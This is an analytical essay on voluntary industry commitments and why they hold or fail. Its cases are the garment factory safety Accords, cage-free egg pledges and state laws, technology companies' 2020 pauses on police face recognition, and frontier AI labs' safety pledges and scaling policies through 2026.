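Factory owners had reason to complain about how the Accord divided costs. The companies' fees paid for finding hazards, but the factories had to fix them and hope their customers would pay enough to cover the work. A buyer could promise "feasible" terms and still bargain for a lower price on the next order. It would be hard to prove that this price had made a new fire door unaffordable, which may be one reason the unions brought only two cases. In arbitration, the complaint was at least serious enough for two brands to settle.

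The Accord also missed many workers. It covered every supplier of a signatory company, including subcontractors, but a brand could list only the factories it knew about. A former Adidas executive told Bloomberg News that factories often pass work to others in busy months. After the Tazreen fire, both Walmart and Sears said they had fired suppliers for using the factory without permission. The programme had 1,773 factories in 2026, well under half of the 4,500 that Walmart and Gap had mentioned in 2011. A government initiative was supposed to handle others, but insiders told The Financial Express that most of its factories had closed. Fatal accidents have continued. In September 2026, a gas cylinder explosion and fire at a textile factory killed at least nine people, according to *Textile factory explosion kills nine in Bangladesh* (Singsit, 2026).

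### Bangladesh and Pakistan up to 2026

A second Accord replaced the first in 2018, and signatories have carried out their commitments in Bangladesh through the RMG Sustainability Council since it took over. Progress after the handover disappointed labour activists, who complained that the council inspected too few factories during the pandemic. The Daily Star's *Not much done since Accord left* reported that 1,039 factories were still not fully safe. The factory owners' association admitted that progress might be slower than expected but insisted that no agreement signed abroad could override Bangladeshi law.

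In 2021 the companies and unions signed the International Accord, which could extend to other countries. They renewed it in 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension for three more. According to the International Accord, by September 2026 it had 300 signatories, more than any earlier version, and they bought from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan with over 3.4 million workers.

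More than 100 brands signed a renewed agreement for Pakistan that took effect in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2029. FashionUnited's *Fashion brands reaffirm support for Pakistan Accord for factory safety* reports that PVH was among them. IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026) reports that four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, said they would not sign. These four brands can now buy from factories that their rivals have paid to inspect.

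Some Pakistani manufacturers object that a private body abroad can cause them to lose customers. The factories did not sign the agreement, but the brands that did can take their orders elsewhere. Naqvi (2026), in *Who Controls Pakistan's Factories?*, notes that the Accord's committee planned in September 2025 to discuss widening its complaints system beyond health and safety. The renewed agreement did not widen the system and passes other complaints on to the brands, but Naqvi asks who decides whether a dispute over overtime or maternity benefits counts as a safety matter.

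## Cage-free egg campaigns and the egg producers

About a decade ago, hundreds of American food companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, but nobody could take them to arbitration for breaking that promise, as unions could with clothing brands under the Bangladesh Accord. Most of the companies set a deadline of 2025, and many missed it, including several of the largest grocery chains. Even so, about 48% of American laying hens lived outside cages in May 2026, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*. In the early 2010s, only about 5% of eggs came from cage-free or free-range farms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Table Egg Production and Hen Welfare*. State laws explain a large part of the change.

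### Nineteen cents a dozen

A conventional cage holds six to ten hens and typically gives each one 67 square inches of floor, less than a sheet of letter paper. Cage-free hens usually live indoors too, but they can walk around the barn and lay in nesting boxes. Their eggs cost about 19 cents a dozen more to produce, according to Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren’t cage-free* (2026). That difference is small compared with ordinary swings in egg prices. Agri-Pulse (2026) reported that the retail price of a dozen had fallen from $5.90 to $2.50 in a year as bird flu receded.

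The price gap between caged and cage-free eggs is often wider in shops than on farms. The Humane League, an animal welfare group, says that grocers price caged eggs low to attract shoppers and add a large markup to cage-free ones. Suppose a grocer sells caged eggs for $2.50 and cage-free eggs for $4. If it stops selling caged eggs, some customers will go to a competitor and buy the rest of their groceries there too. Part of this disadvantage comes from the grocer's own pricing, since it could keep more of those customers by cutting its markup and selling cage-free eggs for $2.70. But it would then earn less on each cage-free carton.

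Restaurants and food manufacturers have an easier time, because their customers don't compare eggs. A muffin made with a quarter of an egg would cost 0.4 cents more.

A producer that switches to cage-free eggs alone risks spending more without enough buyers to cover the expense. Cage-free barns cost more to buy and run, and grocers seldom promise to buy a fixed quantity for years ahead. Cal-Maine Foods' *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual filing of the largest American egg company, warns investors that customers who commit to cage-free eggs "are under no obligation to continue to do so". DuPont had the same problem with substitutes for CFCs.

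### A welfare rule that limited supply

The producers adopted a common rule before any state required one. United Egg Producers (UEP), whose members own at least 90% of the country's laying hens, started a certification scheme in April 2002. Farms that wanted the UEP Certified label had to give each hen 67 to 86 square inches of space and pass an annual audit. A scientific committee had recommended the standards.

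More room for each hen also means fewer eggs from each barn. A cage with 536 square inches of floor holds ten hens at about 54 square inches each, but only eight at 67. A producer that makes this change alone sells 20% fewer eggs at the same price. If all producers do it, the price goes up and people keep buying eggs. If supply falls by 5% and the price rises by 20%, for example, the industry takes in 14% more money from fewer hens.

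Kraft, Kellogg, General Mills and Nestlé, which buy eggs as ingredients, sued over this and other practices. In November 2023 a federal jury in Illinois unanimously found UEP, Cal-Maine, Rose Acre Farms and the export group United States Egg Marketers liable for conspiring to restrict supply. According to Jenner & Block, the plaintiffs' law firm, the conspiracy included exports as well as early slaughter, early molting and other ways of shrinking flocks. Fortune (2023) reported that the jury also counted limits on cage space among the methods.

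The verdict does not make every shared welfare standard illegal. The judge had ruled that the "rule of reason" applied to each alleged restraint (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Notification of Docket Entry*, 2023). Under that rule, a court weighs a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits instead of condemning it automatically. The verdict still went against the limit on cage space, despite its welfare purpose.

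The jury awarded $17,777,579. The plaintiffs had alleged a conspiracy from 1998 to 2008 with damages through 2012, but the court and jury limited damages to 2004–2008, according to Cal-Maine's statement in Just Food. In September 2024 the judge let the verdict stand (Wood, 2024, *Ill. Judge Won't Crack Jury's $18M Egg Price-Fixing Verdict*). After the usual tripling, the final judgment that November came to $43.6 million. The defendants posted bonds to preserve their right to appeal, and Cal-Maine asked for a new trial. In July 2026 the plaintiffs were still asking the court for an update on the post-trial motions, so no appeal had been decided (MLex, 2026, *Cal-Maine says US DOJ settlement doesn't justify lifting stay*).

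Cal-Maine maintains that the scheme "was not designed to restrict supply and affect prices". In a statement carried by Business Wire, it said that nearly all its customers still require the standard, and that the plaintiffs themselves still ask for certified or otherwise humanely produced eggs. That is a decent argument that the scheme is worth something to buyers, but it says little about why producers adopted it. An earlier jury in a related case had found for Rose Acre Farms and its co-defendants, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn, so the evidence was probably not overwhelming. (A separate federal case that Cal-Maine and two other producers agreed to settle in June 2026 concerns the manipulation of price quotations, as Duane Morris' *Egg Price-Fixing Settlements Signal DOJ's Intensifying Focus on Commodity Benchmark Manipulation* (2026) explains.)

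When a common standard also reduces output, an industry's enthusiasm for it is poor evidence that it cares about the practice.

### The deal with the Humane Society

The Humane Society of the United States, the country's largest animal protection group, launched a campaign against all cages in 2005 and then took the question to voters. In 2008 Californians voted to ban conventional cages from 2015, although the egg industry had spent millions of dollars opposing the ban. Michigan passed a law in 2009 to phase out cages. In 2010 Ohio agreed to allow no new cages in exchange for the end of a ballot campaign, and California extended its rule to eggs from other states. By 2011 the Humane Society was preparing ballot measures in Washington and Oregon.

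On July 7, 2011, UEP and the Humane Society announced that they would jointly ask Congress for a national standard. *Egg industry, Humane Society propose cage laws* (Jalonick, 2011) described the industry as threatened with a series of state laws. UEP's president, Gene Gregory, said that producers faced ballot initiatives "our industry cannot win even if we raise millions of dollars". He also told the trade publication WATTAgNet that a single standard would spare retailers with stores in several states from trade barriers between those states.

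The producers agreed to replace conventional cages over 15 to 16 years with "enriched" ones, which have perches, nesting boxes and scratching areas. Each hen would eventually get 124 or 144 square inches of space, depending on the breed. In return, the Humane Society dropped its demand for cage-free barns and promised not to support further state measures, lawsuits or undercover investigations against UEP's members.

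The bill would have banned the sale of eggs that did not meet the standard, so no large producer could have undercut the rest. It may also have appealed to the producers because they had faced antitrust suits since 2008, partly over their own rule on cage space, and a law would have required bigger cages without any agreement among competitors. It might also have raised prices, since a building would have held roughly half as many hens at 124 square inches per hen as at 67. There is no direct evidence that UEP's leaders wanted this.

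There is better evidence that many producers did not want the deal. UEP's executive committee approved it in several split votes and never put it to the full membership. The board members who voted yes reportedly represented 45% of the industry.

The bill attracted 153 co-sponsors in the House and 19 in the Senate in its first Congress, but neither chamber voted on it then or after it was reintroduced in 2013. Some egg farmers opposed it, and others worried that small farms could not afford new cages, though it exempted farms with fewer than 3,000 hens. The strongest resistance came from cattle and pork producers. The 2013 version explicitly exempted their animals, but they feared that once Congress regulated henhouses it would move on to pigs. When supporters tried to attach the bill to the farm bill, the package of agricultural law that Congress periodically renews, Senator Mike Johanns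 warned that it would "bring the farm bill down". The egg producers had agreed on the rule with their fiercest critic but still failed to get it, and most of the opposition came from political allies that did not compete with them.

The Humane Farming Association, a smaller animal group, had campaigned against what it called the "Rotten Egg Bill", arguing that an enriched cage was still a cage and that the law could override stricter state rules. Later events somewhat support its position. If the bill had passed in 2012, its 2024 target would have been at least 113 square inches each for 55% of hens, nearly all of them still in cages. By 2026 almost half of American hens were cage-free, though no national law required more room for the rest.

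### One company after another

Campaigners had also been pressing the companies that buy eggs. In April 2012, after working with the Humane Society for five years, Burger King promised to go cage-free by 2017. Progress became much faster around 2016. In March 2016, Albertsons and Kroger promised to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025. Supervalu made the same promise later that month, though only about 12% of the eggs it sold were cage-free. Fortune (2016) attributed the long deadlines to a shortage of cage-free eggs.

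Each pledge made the next one easier to get. A grocer that had resisted because its rivals sold cheap caged eggs could no longer make that argument once the rivals had promised to stop. Each remaining holdout also became a more likely target. If campaigners can run five serious campaigns at once, a grocer's chance of being picked rises from one in five when 25 are holding out to certainty when only five remain. Publix promised to go cage-free by 2026 after an intensive campaign by the Humane Society and Mercy For Animals. By then 25 American and Canadian grocers had made the commitment and only Hy-Vee was left, according to VegNews' *Publix Finally Commits to Going Cage-Free*.

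The campaigns were cheap to run. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, cited an estimate by Saulius Šimčikas of the research group Rethink Priorities that such campaigns affected 12 to 160 years of animal life per dollar spent. If companies kept only a third of their promises, the lowest figure would still be four years per dollar.

Signing also cost the companies little, because promises due in nine years required little spending at first and most were subject to supply, affordability and customer demand. According to Cal-Maine, few companies backed their promises with long-term contracts to buy cage-free eggs, which would have given farmers a reason to build barns. Within about two years, some producers had stopped converting barns because of weak demand, Marriott and Burger King had postponed their earlier deadlines, and Disney and Hilton had only partly met theirs. In a survey from that time,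 the largest producers correctly predicted that most hens would still be in cages in 2025.

### Who kept their promises

Campaign groups produce most of the figures on whether companies keep their cage-free pledges. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of these groups, reported in 2025 that companies worldwide had fulfilled 92% of pledges with deadlines up to 2024, up from 89% a year earlier (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). This rate looks much better than the American results because it leaves out the pledges due in 2025. It is also based on the number of companies, not the number of eggs. If nine small restaurant chains keep their pledges and one supermarket chain does not, the rate is 90%, even if the supermarket chain sells most of the eggs.

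Grocery and convenience stores sell about 55% of American table eggs, while restaurants and other food-service businesses sell about 12%. Vox reported in March 2026 that Costco, Trader Joe's and BJ's had mostly kept their cage-free pledges. Target, Meijer and Sam's Club had made moderate progress, and Walmart, Kroger and Publix were far behind. Aldi, Albertsons, Wegmans and H-E-B did not publish their progress. Josh Balk, who runs the Accountability Board, which presses companies to keep such pledges, blames grocers for the national cage-free share being about 48% rather than 80%.

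Food manufacturers have a mixed record, although eggs are a small part of what most of them sell. Hershey, Danone, Hain Celestial and Campbell's have gone entirely cage-free, according to a Humane League report described in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026). Land O'Lakes and the baker Flowers Foods missed the 2025 deadline and removed their cage-free policies.

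Even a company that reports its progress can overstate it by measuring revenue instead of eggs sold. If cage-free eggs sell for $4 and caged eggs for $2, a shop that sells equal numbers of each gets 67% of its egg revenue from cage-free ones. Target has switched from reporting revenue to reporting units sold, a change The Humane League welcomed. The national count of hens is less prone to this kind of distortion. USDA (2026), the federal agriculture department, used data from producers and other sources to estimate that there were 148.8 million cage-free hens in June 2026.

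### Who wanted cage-free eggs

The best evidence that a company wanted the change, or at least found it cheap, is that it kept its promise while competitors broke theirs. By that test, Costco and Trader Joe's look sincere. They also show that a grocer can stop selling most caged eggs and stay in business, though their customers may be less likely than Walmart's to switch stores over the price of eggs.

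Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion and Stop & Shop, looks more like a company that simply yielded to pressure. In late 2024 it moved its cage-free deadline from 2025 to 2032, citing bird flu, high prices and a lack of customer demand. Bird flu was a real obstacle, but it hit caged farms harder at some times and cage-free farms harder at others, and customer demand had not been the main reason for the promise. Campaigners then protested at the company's headquarters near Amsterdam and ran Super Bowl advertisements in New England, where it has many stores. In March 2026 it agreed to two-year targets, annual reports and signs pointing shoppers to cage-free cartons. It kept the 2032 deadline, so a year of pressure produced a promise that outsiders could check but not an earlier end to cages.

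Shoppers' preferences are also hard to infer. The Humane League cites a finding that 85% of American adults consider caging hens unacceptable, yet many buy the cheapest carton. These choices can be consistent, because one shopper who pays more helps very few hens, while a ban would make everyone else pay more too. A survey that UEP itself commissioned found four-to-one support for legislation to replace conventional cages with enriched ones.

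### State laws against pledges

Ten states have passed laws or regulations requiring cage-free eggs or more space for hens. Seven of them, with about 23% of the American population, had cage-free laws in effect by July 2026, according to Cal-Maine Foods. If people there eat as many eggs as other Americans, and the laws make all of those eggs cage-free, those states account for about 23 of the 48 percentage points. The remaining 25 points come from states with 77% of the population, where roughly a third of eggs would then be cage-free. Not all of that third is due to pledges, because it includes organic eggs and others that shoppers would have chosen anyway.

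The laws therefore did much more where they applied. In California, Kroger has to meet the same rule as Costco, and so does an Iowa farm that sells eggs there. Pledges reached states that would probably never pass such a law, but companies that kept their word there still faced competition from those that didn't. The two approaches also helped each other, since a farm that builds cage-free barns for California can also supply a Texas restaurant chain that has pledged to buy cage-free eggs.

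The federal government can override state laws, however. In 2013 the House passed a provision by Representative Steve King that would have stopped states from imposing their farming standards on food produced elsewhere, but the final farm bill left it out. Pork producers challenged California's newer law, Proposition 12, which sets space requirements for pigs as well as hens, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2023. Members of Congress responded with more bills to override such laws, including the Save Our Bacon Act of 2025. In July 2025 the Justice Department sued California, arguing that its egg rules raised prices across the country and conflicted with federal law. The suit was dismissed in March 2026, but Cal-Maine still warns investors that similar suits could follow.

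## Technology companies and police face recognition

On May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the country. In June, three of the largest American technology companies announced within four days that they were withdrawing face recognition software from the police. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition, Amazon paused police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police departments until there was a national law. But most police departments bought their software from smaller specialist companies that had made no such pledges.

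### Microsoft asks for a law

Face recognition software measures a face in a photograph and looks for a close match among other photographs. A phone makes one comparison, to check that the person holding it is its owner. Police usually want a one-to-many search, which compares an unknown face with every picture in a database.

Microsoft first called for regulation in July 2018 and set out the laws it wanted that December. Microsoft's *Facial recognition* warned of a "commercial race to the bottom", with companies "forced to choose between social responsibility and market success". The Staffordshire potters made the same argument. If Microsoft turns down a police force that plans to misuse the software, a less careful company gets the sale.

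Microsoft wanted a law that required sellers of face recognition software to explain its limits and let outsiders test it for accuracy and bias. People would have to review the results before using them to make serious decisions. Police could use the software to follow a particular person through public places only with a court order or in an emergency. Shops would have to put up a notice, but anyone who walked in would count as having consented. Microsoft acknowledged that consumer groups would want more than this, and that European law already required more.

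These rules would not have burdened Microsoft much. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had just ranked Microsoft's software at or near the top of 127 algorithms. Neither Amazon nor IBM had submitted software for that review, according to FedScoop's *Microsoft president won't commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*. Compulsory testing would therefore have publicized Microsoft's strength and perhaps its rivals' weakness. The court-order rule also did not cover a common police use, searching a database of arrest photographs for one face.

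### Whose faces the software got wrong

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested in April and May 2017 how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men from women in photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments. Random guessing would have produced an error rate of 50%. *Gender Shades* reports error rates between 0% and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

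Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, so these figures don't measure how often police would identify the wrong person. In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran a test closer to police work, using Amazon's image analysis service, Rekognition, to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

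In the ACLU's test, Amazon's software wrongly matched about 5% of Congress, although it made only one false match in roughly 480,000 comparisons, because each search involved 25,000 comparisons. At the same error rate, a database ten times as large would produce ten times as many false matches. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches. The software wrongly matched about one in ten of them, compared with one in 25 of their colleagues. The ACLU used Amazon's default settings. A police force that required a closer match would get fewer false matches but would also miss more of the people it was looking for.

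Companies could reduce these errors without giving up any customers. By August 2018, Microsoft had narrowed the gap between its best and worst groups on the *Gender Shades* test from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5, and IBM had narrowed its gap from 34.4 to 16.7. Amazon, which had been left out of the first test, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. But the ACLU also objected that police could use the software to track protesters and immigrants. Better accuracy makes that tracking easier, so only a limit on use would meet this objection.

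### What they were selling

Amazon had been promoting its face recognition service, Rekognition, to police agencies from Oregon to Florida, according to ACLU's *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*. It advertised that the service could pick out up to 100 faces in one image and follow people in real time through surveillance cameras. A sheriff's department in Oregon was already using it to search arrest photographs. By July 2018, nearly 70 civil rights groups, more than 150,000 members of the public, and some of Amazon's own employees and shareholders had asked the company to stop supplying the government, but it continued for almost two more years.

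Microsoft said in 2020 that it had no police departments as customers, and credited its principles. But between September 2017 and December 2018 it repeatedly tried to sell face recognition to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* describes several demonstrations, a training session at Microsoft's office in Virginia and a pilot. The DEA had not bought the software by November 2018, partly because of the criticism the FBI was getting for using similar technology.

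Microsoft was therefore pitching to the DEA before and after its first call for regulation. This doesn't prove that the call was insincere, although it looks hypocritical. A company in a prisoner's dilemma competes for every sale until a rule stops everyone, even if it favors the rule. But the emails do show that Microsoft had no objection in principle to supplying law enforcement.

### Four days in June

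IBM was the first to announce its position on face recognition, in a letter to Congress on June 8, 2020. Amazon followed on June 10, and critics asked that week why Microsoft had said nothing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the company's position in a live interview on June 11. *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police* (Bekker, 2020) quotes all three statements, whose terms differed considerably.

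| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | Offering "general purpose" face recognition software to any customer | Police use of Rekognition's face recognition | Sales of face recognition to US police departments |
| **How long** | No end date | One year | Until a national law "grounded in human rights" |
| **What stayed open or unclear** | Support for existing clients; software that was not "general purpose" | Federal agencies | Federal agencies; police abroad |

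IBM's promise was the broadest, but it depended on what "general purpose" meant. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cites a report that the company would keep supporting existing users of the software. Amazon hoped a year would give Congress time to act. Microsoft would decide for itself whether a law was good enough, as DuPont had reserved the right to decide which ozone research was credible.

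None of the three companies made its promise depend on the others, unlike the clothing companies that waited for four signatures in 2012. If the main obstacle had been fear of losing customers to one another, they would have had good reason to add such a condition. Two of them waited for Congress instead. Microsoft could act alone because it had no police customers to lose.

Thorbecke (2020) reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* that some campaigners called Amazon's ban a "public relations stunt". Others wanted the companies to make their bans permanent. The companies also faced pressure from opponents of the bans. On June 12 Richard Grenell, a former acting director of national intelligence, wrote on Twitter that Microsoft should lose its federal contracts over its pledge, and President Trump shared the message. When an interviewer asked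 Smith the following week whether Microsoft's pledge extended to federal law enforcement, he would not commit himself, saying that federal agencies did a lot more than law enforcement.

### How the promises held up

Congress passed no law within the year. In May 2021 Amazon extended its pause "until further notice", according to *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, a Reuters report, and two years later it said the pause was still in force. Amazon had given more precise terms in 2022, when it told shareholders that the moratorium covered police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations". Those terms do not cover other features or purposes, and may not cover other agencies.

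The Justice Department later disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, called Project Tyr. Rekognition can analyse images without identifying anyone, and neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to face recognition. A former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition's biometric services to British police. Amazon denied breaking its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Neither case proves a breach, but both show how hard one would be to detect, because a software subscription, unlike a cigarette commercial, is visible only to the buyer and the seller.

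IBM's next contract was easier to find because the British government announced it in July 2023 (Home Office, 2023). Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM would receive £54.7 million to build a biometrics platform that matched fingerprints first, then faces for immigration officials, and finally faces for the police. IBM replied that it still sold no general-purpose face recognition. It said the platform compared suspects with a database and could not process video, so nobody could use it to pick faces out of a crowd.

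IBM kept its word on a literal reading, since a system built for one ministry is not general-purpose software. But the platform runs one-to-many searches, which IBM had described in September 2020 as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance". Anyone who took the 2020 letter as a promise to stay out of police face recognition had good reason to feel misled. The letter defined no terms and named nobody to settle disputes, so IBM's critics could complain but could not take the company to arbitration, as garment unions did with companies in Bangladesh.

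Microsoft began to require customers to apply for access to its face recognition services and gave existing customers a year to get approval, according to its announcement of the policy. It also sells access to OpenAI's language models through its Azure cloud service, and in an updated code of conduct for that service it barred American police departments from using the models for face recognition. The same update barred police anywhere in the world from using them to identify people in real time with mobile or dashboard cameras, according to Quartz. The code's ban on face recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States" still does not cover federal agencies such as the FBI and the DEA.

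### Police bought elsewhere

In the interview announcing Microsoft's pledge, Smith gave the main reason to doubt it would achieve much. He said Black Americans would be no better off if every responsible company gave up the market "to those that are not prepared to take a stand". When Amazon extended its pause a year later, The Independent noted that most police departments looked to lesser-known firms for the technology.

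Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 police departments use face recognition, and that 90 buy it from specialists and ten from Amazon. If Amazon stops selling it and all ten switch to a specialist, the number of users does not change. If five switch and five stop using face recognition, it falls to 95. Like the whalers outside Schelling's ration, the specialists gain from each company that withdraws. They also had less to fear from a boycott, because they sold mainly to the police rather than to shoppers.

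The pledges may still have slowed the spread of the technology. The ACLU's whole test of Congress cost $12.33, so Amazon could probably have sold searches cheaply to small departments that would never have signed a contract with a specialist. Nobody knows how many would have bought them. Federal use has grown regardless. The FBI listed 19 uses of AI in 2024 and 50 in 2025, including face recognition, according to Ground News' *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*.

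Laws that restrict the police avoid this problem because they apply whoever sells the software. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had passed such laws before the 2020 pledges, and the council of King County, which includes Seattle, was considering a ban in May 2021. Washington State had passed a milder law in March 2020. It allowed police to use face recognition in investigations with a warrant or in an emergency, and required suppliers to let others test their products. But legal limits don't always last either. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal in Britain ruled that South Wales Police's use of face recognition had breached privacy rights and equality law. The force stopped using it but later resumed.

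### A cheap sacrifice or a bid to shape the law

One explanation for the pledges is that the protests let the companies drop a small, troublesome business they already disliked. The business was probably small, given that Microsoft had no police departments as customers and most departments bought from specialists. There is much less evidence that the companies disliked it. Microsoft had courted the DEA for more than a year. In early 2020 Amazon was still consulting police customers and civil society groups about new contract terms that would require police to disclose publicly that they used face recognition. Amazon would hardly have done this if it had been planning to leave the business.

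The other explanation, which fits Microsoft best, is that the companies paused to influence legislation. Washington's law required outside testing and, except in emergencies, court approval. These were two of the main rules Microsoft had asked for in 2018, and Smith recommended the law as a model for the federal government. Cities were choosing bans at the time, and he wanted to get beyond "a binary conversation of 'permit it or ban it'". A national law like Washington's would have ended Microsoft's pause and let it sell to police departments under rules it could easily meet.

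Amazon extended its pause on police use of face recognition after Congress failed to act, although it had no bill to wait for and set no new end date. If the pause had only been a bargaining tool, Amazon should have lost interest in it by then. The extension is consistent with Amazon having wanted police customers in 2018 and later finding that they brought more trouble than money. Protest seems to have made the business less attractive to Amazon, rather than freeing the company to do what it had always preferred.

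Federal agencies are the best test of how much the companies were willing to give up. They could be valuable customers for many other products, and Grenell's message showed that a pledge could put those sales at risk. In June 2020, neither Amazon nor Microsoft clearly said that its pledge covered federal agencies, even after the ACLU asked about the FBI, the DEA and the immigration authorities by name.

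## AI labs' safety pledges, 2023 to 2026

In 2020, Amazon and Microsoft separately announced limits on selling face recognition to the police. In July 2023, they joined five other companies in making a shared set of AI safety promises to the White House. A different group of companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, also published their own detailed safety policies. None of these documents set a penalty for breaking a promise. California and the European Union have since made some of the promised practices compulsory. Anthropic, which published the first of the labs' policies, has dropped its promise to stop unilaterally if it cannot make a model safe.

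### From the White House to Seoul

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight promises. The companies would test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run a copy. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

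The July text covered only models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model already released, so a company that never built such a model had promised nothing about its products. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Neither text assigned anyone to check what the companies did.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including some from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company also promised to decide what level of risk was intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The common deadline made it easy to see which companies were late. But each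 company set its own risk limit, so it could keep its promise by setting a high one.

Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if tests showed that a model had certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar policies. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for abilities it rates "High", and during development as well for those it rates "Critical". Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and matches them with security and deployment measures. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, eleven companies had followed Anthropic's example by early 2026. So at least four of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had still not published a comparable policy.

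### What a lab may do if its rivals are careless

If a lab holds back a dangerous model, a rival may still release one just like it. All three labs allowed themselves exceptions to their pledges in that case.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any other developer that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would press the US government to regulate.

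In April 2025, OpenAI added its exception, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not add much to the overall risk. Google DeepMind set a looser condition in the February 2025 revision of its framework. It presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

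OpenAI's exception is the easiest for outsiders to follow, because releases are public and OpenAI promised to announce any change. Anthropic's 2024 exception depended partly on how close rivals were to finishing models that nobody outside those companies had seen. In all three cases, the lab itself would decide whether the condition had been met. The clothing brands' 2012 plan for Bangladesh, by contrast, was conditional on four signatures, which anyone could count.

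### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. The old version committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they did not. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding measures, such as security strong enough to keep out government hackers, are now recommendations.

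Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead, and a list of safety goals that it describes as ambitious but not binding.

Two promises to delay remain, both in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). They apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace or greatly speed up a top research team. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it at least matches their safety. If some rivals are close behind and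 at least one can't make that argument, Anthropic has not promised to delay, though it remains free to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. This ambiguity made it hard to persuade other labs or governments to act. Anthropic also said that the US government had become more interested in growth and competition than in safety, and that it could not meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited a finding by the think tank RAND that the strictest level of security was "currently not possible".

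The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful lab stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Staffordshire potters had claimed only that a manufacturer acting alone could not stop the practice. Anthropic also claims that everyone would be less safe if it lost. This claim is convenient for Anthropic because it makes continuing to compete the responsible choice. It may also be true, but nobody has tested it. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

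Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but later viewed it more favourably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a dangerous model, and that other labs will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. A pause would also have been a believable warning because it would have hurt Anthropic, while a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release would attract much less attention. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it better to admit this than to keep a promise nobody would honour. They also point out that if this really is a collective action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

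In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also credited Anthropic for its honesty but thought it was giving up on hard commitments altogether. He noted that no step in the new policy necessarily stops a release.

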